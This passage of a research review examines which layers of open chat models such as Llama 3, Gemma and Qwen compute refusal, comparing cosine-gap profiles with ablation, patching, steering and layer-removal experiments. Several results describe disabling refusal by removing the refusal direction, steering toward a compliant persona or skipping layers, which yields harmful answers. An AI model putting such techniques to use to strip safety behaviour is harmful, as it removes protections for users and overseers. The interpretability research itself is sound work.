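| Llama-2-7B (32) | Shen Li's team, 100 of each; Zhao, Li and Sun, 500 harmful | Cosine gap opens and widens over layers 6 to 14 | Removing layers: strongest at layer 2, almost nothing after layer 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b (24) | COAI Research, paired prompts | A classifier detects harm with 91% accuracy by layer 7 | Steering: strongest at layers 12 to 17 |

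Many of the apparent disagreements come from comparing interventions that measure different things.

### The middle layers of Llama 3

The Llama 3 results are the best evidence for the similarity method. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the cosine gap opens over a range of layers that ends at layer 12, and Arditi and colleagues chose the direction from that layer for its effect on refusal. *COSMIC* made a similar choice, but it ranked its candidates by cosine similarity, so its result is not an independent causal check. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of the model, the two informal replications found the strongest effects at layer 12 and at layers 8 to 11.

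All these interventions point to the layers where the gap between harmful and harmless prompts opens. The gap is widest in later layers, and a researcher who picked those would have missed the earlier range.

The two replications differ by up to four layers, which may be due to their methods rather than the model. The first removed a direction at a single layer and counted the refusals that turned into answers. The second took the direction from one layer and removed it throughout the network, which tests how well that direction works at other layers. The second also used pairs of prompts that differed only in intent, while the first used unrelated everyday instructions as its harmless set. Layer numbering can also shift a result by one, because some researchers record the residual stream as it enters a layer and others as it leaves.

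There is a simple reason why removing a direction should work best around the point where the gap stops opening. Removal at layer $\ell$ deletes what the layers up to $\ell$ have written, and this matters only to later layers that read it. Let $w(\ell)$ be the share of the refusal signal that is in the stream after layer $\ell$, and $u(\ell)$ the share of the reading that happens after that layer. The effect of removal is then roughly

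$$E(\ell)=w(\ell)\,u(\ell)$$

Suppose that in a ten-layer model, layers 3 to 6 each write a quarter of the signal, and layers 6 to 9 each do a quarter of the reading:

| After layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the stream, $w$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading still to come, $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effect of removal, $E$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

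Removing the signal works best after layers 5 and 6, although layers 3 and 4 write just as much of it. The signal stays at full size to the end of the model, where removing it has no effect. A causal peak of this kind marks the transition from the layers that write the signal to the layers that use it.

Results from Siu and colleagues fit this account. In four models, they tested the direction from each layer at that same layer. The best layers were all close to the middle: 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 of 32 in Phi-4-Mini, 17 of 40 in Mistral Small 3.2 and 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They also measured how much each earlier attention and feed-forward part contributed to the direction. In the Mistral and Qwen models, a single attention part 7 to 10 layers earlier contributed more than many closer parts, so the best layer for removing the direction came well after an important source of it.

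The same account explains why the second replication found such similar directions in later layers. Once the layers have written the signal, the residual stream carries it forward, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts keeps the same direction until a later layer adds something large to the stream. High similarity between late directions indicates that the signal changes little in those layers.

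*HARC* found a peak in the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions. This suggests another reason why layer 12 may be a good place to intervene in Llama-3.1-8B: removing one direction there also removes part of the other.

### Clear separation, weak effect

Two studies that measured separation and intervened in the same models found that the layers with the clearest separation were poor places to intervene. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* replaced the part of each activation that distinguishes harmful regions with its typical value on harmless prompts, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the answers contained the harmful content. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where separation was clearest, the model gave harmful answers to 7 of the 32 harmful prompts (22%). At layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 5 prompts (16%). The paper concludes that the degree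 of separation does not predict the effect. Testing four layers per model on 32 prompts is enough to refute a strict rule that more separation means more effect, but not to rule out a moderate correlation.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two sets' averages along the difference-in-means direction, divided by the spread within each set. Intervening worked best at layer 10, where removing the direction made the model refuse none of the harmful prompts and adding it made the model refuse 93.8% of the harmless ones. Layer 7 had a higher $d$ (2.49), but no strength of intervention there achieved both effects. The paper infers that the separation at layer 7 reflects something that merely accompanies harm. It could also reflect an early part of the refusal signal that layers 8 to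 10 complete, in which case removing it at layer 7 would not stop those layers from adding the rest.

The results for gpt-oss-20b are similar. A classifier could detect harm at layer 7, steering worked best at layers 12 to 17, and COAI Research estimates that refusal is settled only around layer 20. Steering the last layer had no effect, and that layer reverses much of the accumulated safety signal as it prepares the output, so a drop in separation there would not show where refusal came from. The chat template also made steering much less effective, so the causal results depend on the prompt format as well as the weights.

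Weng and colleagues give a reason to expect such mismatches. They measured how much each attention and feed-forward update to the residual stream improved a classifier's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In all their models, the improvement came from attention and was concentrated in early layers. Feed-forward updates left separation about the same or slightly reduced it, even in the late layers where they did most to make refusal words likely. Separation plotted by layer would therefore rise where attention adds evidence of harm and stay flat where feed-forward updates turn that evidence into a refusal.

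*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* is more favorable to the similarity method, provided the researcher looks at growth from layer to layer. The paper identifies the layer where a prompt's position along the harm direction rises most, typically layer 14 to 18. Removing the direction at that layer while the model generated its answer reduced refusals substantially, whereas removing it at layers 4 and 30 reduced them by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The paper takes this as evidence that the model determines its safety behavior at the layer of fastest growth.

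But layers 4 and 30 are weak comparisons, because almost any middle layer would show a larger effect than either. The harm signal is still close to zero at layer 4, so there is almost nothing to remove, and by layer 30 most of the computation that uses the signal has already happened. Testing layers 10, 12, 20 and 22 would show whether the effect grows with the signal or is equally strong throughout the middle of the network.

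### How redundant refusal is

The first informal replication also tested whether layer 12 is necessary for refusal. After each layer's own direction was removed at all 32 layers, the model stopped refusing 97 of 100 harmful prompts, as judged by keyword matching. When layer 12 was left out of the intervention, it stopped refusing 98. The post concludes that refusal is redundant and that no single layer is necessary.

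The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. The intervention still included the layers after 12, so the removal at layer 13 deleted most of whatever layer 12 had added along a similar direction, and the two conditions were nearly the same. Leaving a layer out of the intervention also keeps that layer intact while disabling the others, so if refusal doesn't return, the layer is not *sufficient* to restore it. Testing whether the layer is *necessary* for refusal requires disabling it and leaving the others intact.

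The counts were also too close to the maximum to show a difference, so a continuous refusal score from the same experiment was more informative. The score was −3.67 with layer 12's direction used throughout the network, −0.98 with each layer's own direction, and −0.96 with layer 12 left out. Layer 12's direction therefore works unusually well across the network, which explains why it is a good direction to measure but doesn't show which layer computes refusal.

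An early result from Siu and colleagues calls for similar caution. They removed the refusal direction from the output of a large set of attention and feed-forward parts, and found that leaving any one part intact made almost no difference. They describe this as redundancy, but it shows that no single part could restore refusal once the others had stopped writing along the direction. If every part were a full backup for the rest, leaving any one of them intact would have brought refusal back.

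Disabling one layer at a time gives better evidence of redundancy. *SafeDepth*, a method that lets a model skip layers to save computation, includes such a test. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, and left the refusal in place for 170. In one of the six, a classifier had already marked the prompt as clearly dangerous at layer 16, yet skipping layer 21 still produced a harmful answer. The result suggests that no single layer is necessary for refusing most prompts, though a model trained to skip layers may be less affected by a missing layer than other models are.

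Removing several neighboring layers' contributions together gives a different result. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the smallest run of layers that accounted for refusal was five to seven layers long, or 11% to 16% of each model. The weights that support harmful answers were not confined to a similarly compact location. Together with the results from *SafeDepth*, this suggests that refusal depends on a band of neighboring layers that can partly compensate for one another. Ablating them one at a time would then give a flat causal profile that no similarity profile could match, even one that identified the right band.

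Within a single model, the layers where suppressing features has an effect can also depend on the kind of request. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, suppressing the features for harmful content affected responses to harmful prompts at layer 20 but hardly at layer 9. Suppressing the features for questions about the model itself had a moderate effect on responses to those questions at layer 9 and about the same effect through layer 31. A contrast set that mixed the two kinds of request would average these patterns, and the result would not accurately describe either kind.

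### Late peaks in patching experiments

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They used the same 256 pairs of prompts to measure the size of the difference-in-means direction and the effect of patching at each layer. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on answers with written reasoning, and by preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

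Their size measure is close to a cosine profile. They divided the length of the direction by the average activation length at that layer. If the harmful and harmless averages both have about that length, the result is about $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

In Qwen3-8B, this measure peaked at layers 22 to 30 under two of the three training methods. Under the third, training on written reasoning, it rose gradually toward the final layers. The patching effect peaked in late layers under all three methods. Patching the residual stream tends to produce larger effects in late layers, so the distance between the two peaks is partly a product of patching itself.

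One patching result seems to contradict the informal replications. In Llama-3.1-8B, under two of the training methods, the patching effect was lowest at layer 12, where removing a direction has its strongest effect in Meta's chat version of the model. This could be because Nguyen's team trained their own chat models, which may refuse differently. The interventions may also reach different tokens. In the replication, the author removed the direction at every token, whereas a patch at the last token alone would leave the harm signal intact at the request's tokens, and later layers could copy it from there again.

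Nguyen's team then tested which profile better identifies the layers to steer. They added the refusal direction either at the five layers where it was largest or at the five with the strongest patching effect, and counted harmful answers to 250 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the rate of harmful answers without steering and at the highest steering strength.

| Model and training | Steering where the direction is largest | Steering where patching is strongest |
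|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, example answers | 43.2% to 35.2% | 43.2% to 39.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, written reasoning | 36.0% to 17.2% | 38.0% to 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, example answers | 32.8% to 5.6% | 31.2% to 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference optimization | 16.4% to 7.6% | 18.8% to 8.4% |

In three of the four comparisons, steering at the layers where the direction was largest reduced harmful answers clearly more, so a similarity-like score predicted the effect of steering better than a causal test did. In the fourth, the drop was slightly larger at the layers chosen by patching (10.4 points against 8.8), although the paper calls the pattern consistent. Steering where the direction was largest also damaged Qwen3-8B. With training on example answers, its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 59% to 30%, so part of the drop in harmful answers may reflect a general loss of ability.

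The comparison also favors the earlier layers for reasons unrelated to refusal. Activations grow with depth, so a vector of a given length changes a late activation less. The team chose the layers where the direction was largest, so if they steered with the same scaled direction they used for the profile, they also applied the longest vectors at those layers. They did not steer at randomly chosen layers, which would have shown how much the choice of layers mattered.

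For Qwen3-8B trained on written reasoning, both profiles peaked at layers 31 to 35. Steering there reduced harmful answers only from 32.4% to 30.8%, so agreement between the profiles did not guarantee that these layers were a good place to intervene.

Late peaks can also come from the design of an experiment. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* steered Llama-3.1-8B toward a compliant persona at layer 20, which lowered its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, and then removed the persona direction at different layers. Refusal returned to 96.8% with removal at layer 20, 85.9% at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, but stayed at 1.9% with removal at layer 18. The paper concludes that a late band of layers controls whether the model expresses a refusal. However, the peak at layer 20 follows from the design, because removal there cancels the vector that was just added, and removal at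 layer 18 comes before the addition. The decline between layers 20 and 24 is more informative, because it shows that the layers in between had already begun to use the persona signal.

### Early layers in Llama 2

Zhao, Li and Sun place refusal earlier than any of the other studies do. They removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and recorded which removals turned a refusal into a harmful answer. For each layer, they then computed the share of harmful prompts for which one of these removals included that layer. The share peaked at about 0.76 for layer 2 and was close to zero after layer 13.

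The layer-removal result partly agrees with the cosine gap, which opens over layers 6 to 14 in the chat version of Llama 2, but its peak at layer 2 comes before the gap opens. Removing a very early layer changes the input to all later layers, so the model might stop refusing because it can no longer process the request well enough to detect the harm. The score also credits every layer in a successful run, including any that made no difference. In the terms of the earlier example, layer removal finds the layers the model needs to *write* the signal, while removing a direction works best after most of the signal has been written. Layer removal will therefore tend to identify earlier layers.

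The same researchers compared two other interventions on early, middle and late groups of seven layers each. The table shows how often harmful prompts received harmful answers.

| Layers | Steering toward harmless prompts | Switching off selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 66.8% | 10.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 58.4% | 8.0% |
| 22 to 28 | 54.8% | 0.4% |
| All layers | 92.8% | 46.8% |

Steering the late layers affects refusal nearly as much as steering the early ones, but switching off neurons in the late layers has hardly any effect. Steering adds a vector half as long as the activation at every layer in the group, which turns the activation by 27° each time if the vector is at right angles to it. A change this large affects the layers after it wherever it is made. Switching off neurons removes only what the layers normally contribute, so it is better evidence of where refusal comes from, although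 a classifier selected the neurons and could have missed important ones. The three groups' effects add up to only 19 points, compared with 47 for all layers. Some of the shortfall comes from the 11 layers outside the groups, but the groups may also compensate for one another.

### Weighing the evidence

The results favor a limited version of the similarity method. In the Llama 3 models, the layers where a gap opens or grows overlap with the layers where removing a direction works best. The layers of greatest separation are often a poor guide. All of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Two of the Llama-3.1 results come from forum posts by individuals. One post scored refusals by keyword, but its author checked the answers and found that the few remaining "refusals" were false matches, so the main result stands.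 The other post compared directions from matched prompts with directions from generic ones and found similar results, but it reports this check only for a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Siu was the lead author of both *COSMIC* and the component study. Zhao, Li and Sun also worked on the 2024 pruning study, which identified layers that conflict with those found by Shen Li's team, so the two results for early layers come largely from one group. Most of the other studies find their directions using Arditi and colleagues' method and use the same few prompt collections, such as AdvBench and Alpaca.

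Part of the agreement is also automatic when the intervention removes the difference-in-means direction, because the similarity score and the intervention then depend on the same difference. At the last token, that difference starts at zero, so the score and the intervention's effect must both be low in the first layers. Both would then rise together for a while even if the direction captured topic and had no special role in refusal, because removing a larger vector disturbs a model more.

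### A direct test

What is missing is an experiment that computes both profiles for many models and correlates them. The natural measure is Spearman's rank correlation.

The two imaginary five-layer models from earlier show why the correlation needs a baseline. Both have cosine gaps of 14°, 31°, 31°, 90° and 103°. Zeroing each layer's update in turn lowered the refusal score by 0, 3, 0, 0 and 3 in the first model, and by 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 in the second. The rank correlation between the gap and the causal effect is 0.44 for the first model and 0.73 for the second. In the second model, the layer number alone gives a correlation of 0.71, so the similarity profile adds almost nothing beyond the fact that the last layer matters.

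A useful version of the experiment could work as follows:

1. Take at least 20 chat models from several families, and compute the similarity profiles on one collection of matched harmful and harmless prompts. Include the cosine gap, its growth from layer to layer, and CKA with a table of harm labels.
2. Measure the causal profiles on prompts from a different source, so that shared wording cannot produce the agreement.
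3. Use at least one intervention that does not involve the difference-in-means direction, such as replacing a layer's update with its average over harmless prompts. Repeat it on pairs and longer runs of neighboring layers, to detect backups.
4. Compare the similarity profile's success with that of the layer number, a fixed rule such as "40% to 50% of the way up", and random blocks of layers of the same width.

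The baselines in the last step are hard to beat. The best layers for removing a direction are so often near the middle that the fixed rule would do well without any recorded activations. Three layers chosen at random from 32 would include the most important one 9% of the time, and a wider block would include it more often.

Comparisons of similarity scores with causal test results should count each model as one observation. Neighboring layers have similar values on both measures, so treating 32 layers as 32 independent observations would make chance agreement look significant. Versions of the same model are also closely related and shouldn't be treated as independent.

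Noise in the causal profile limits how strongly it can correlate with a similarity profile. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the new ranking of attention and feed-forward parts by patching effect had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the original in one Gemma model but only 0.39 in another. Two runs of one Gemma model gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. If a similarity profile correlates at 0.95 with a repeat of itself, and a causal profile at only 0.45, the correlation between the two is unlikely to exceed about 0.65, the square root of 0.95 × 0.45, even if both measure the same thing. Each study should report how well its profiles reproduce on a fresh half of the prompts.

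These tests take little computing power. If refusal is scored from the first token, the model doesn't have to generate full answers, and testing three interventions at each of 32 layers on 200 prompts takes 19,200 runs. Full answers are needed only for a sample, to check that the model is still coherent.

The meaning of a positive result would depend on the intervention. If growth in the cosine gap predicted the effect of averaging out a layer's update in new model families better than the layer number did, researchers could use it to shortlist layers that compute refusal. If it predicted only the effect of removing the direction, it would still help them choose where to steer, but the signal could originate several layers earlier.
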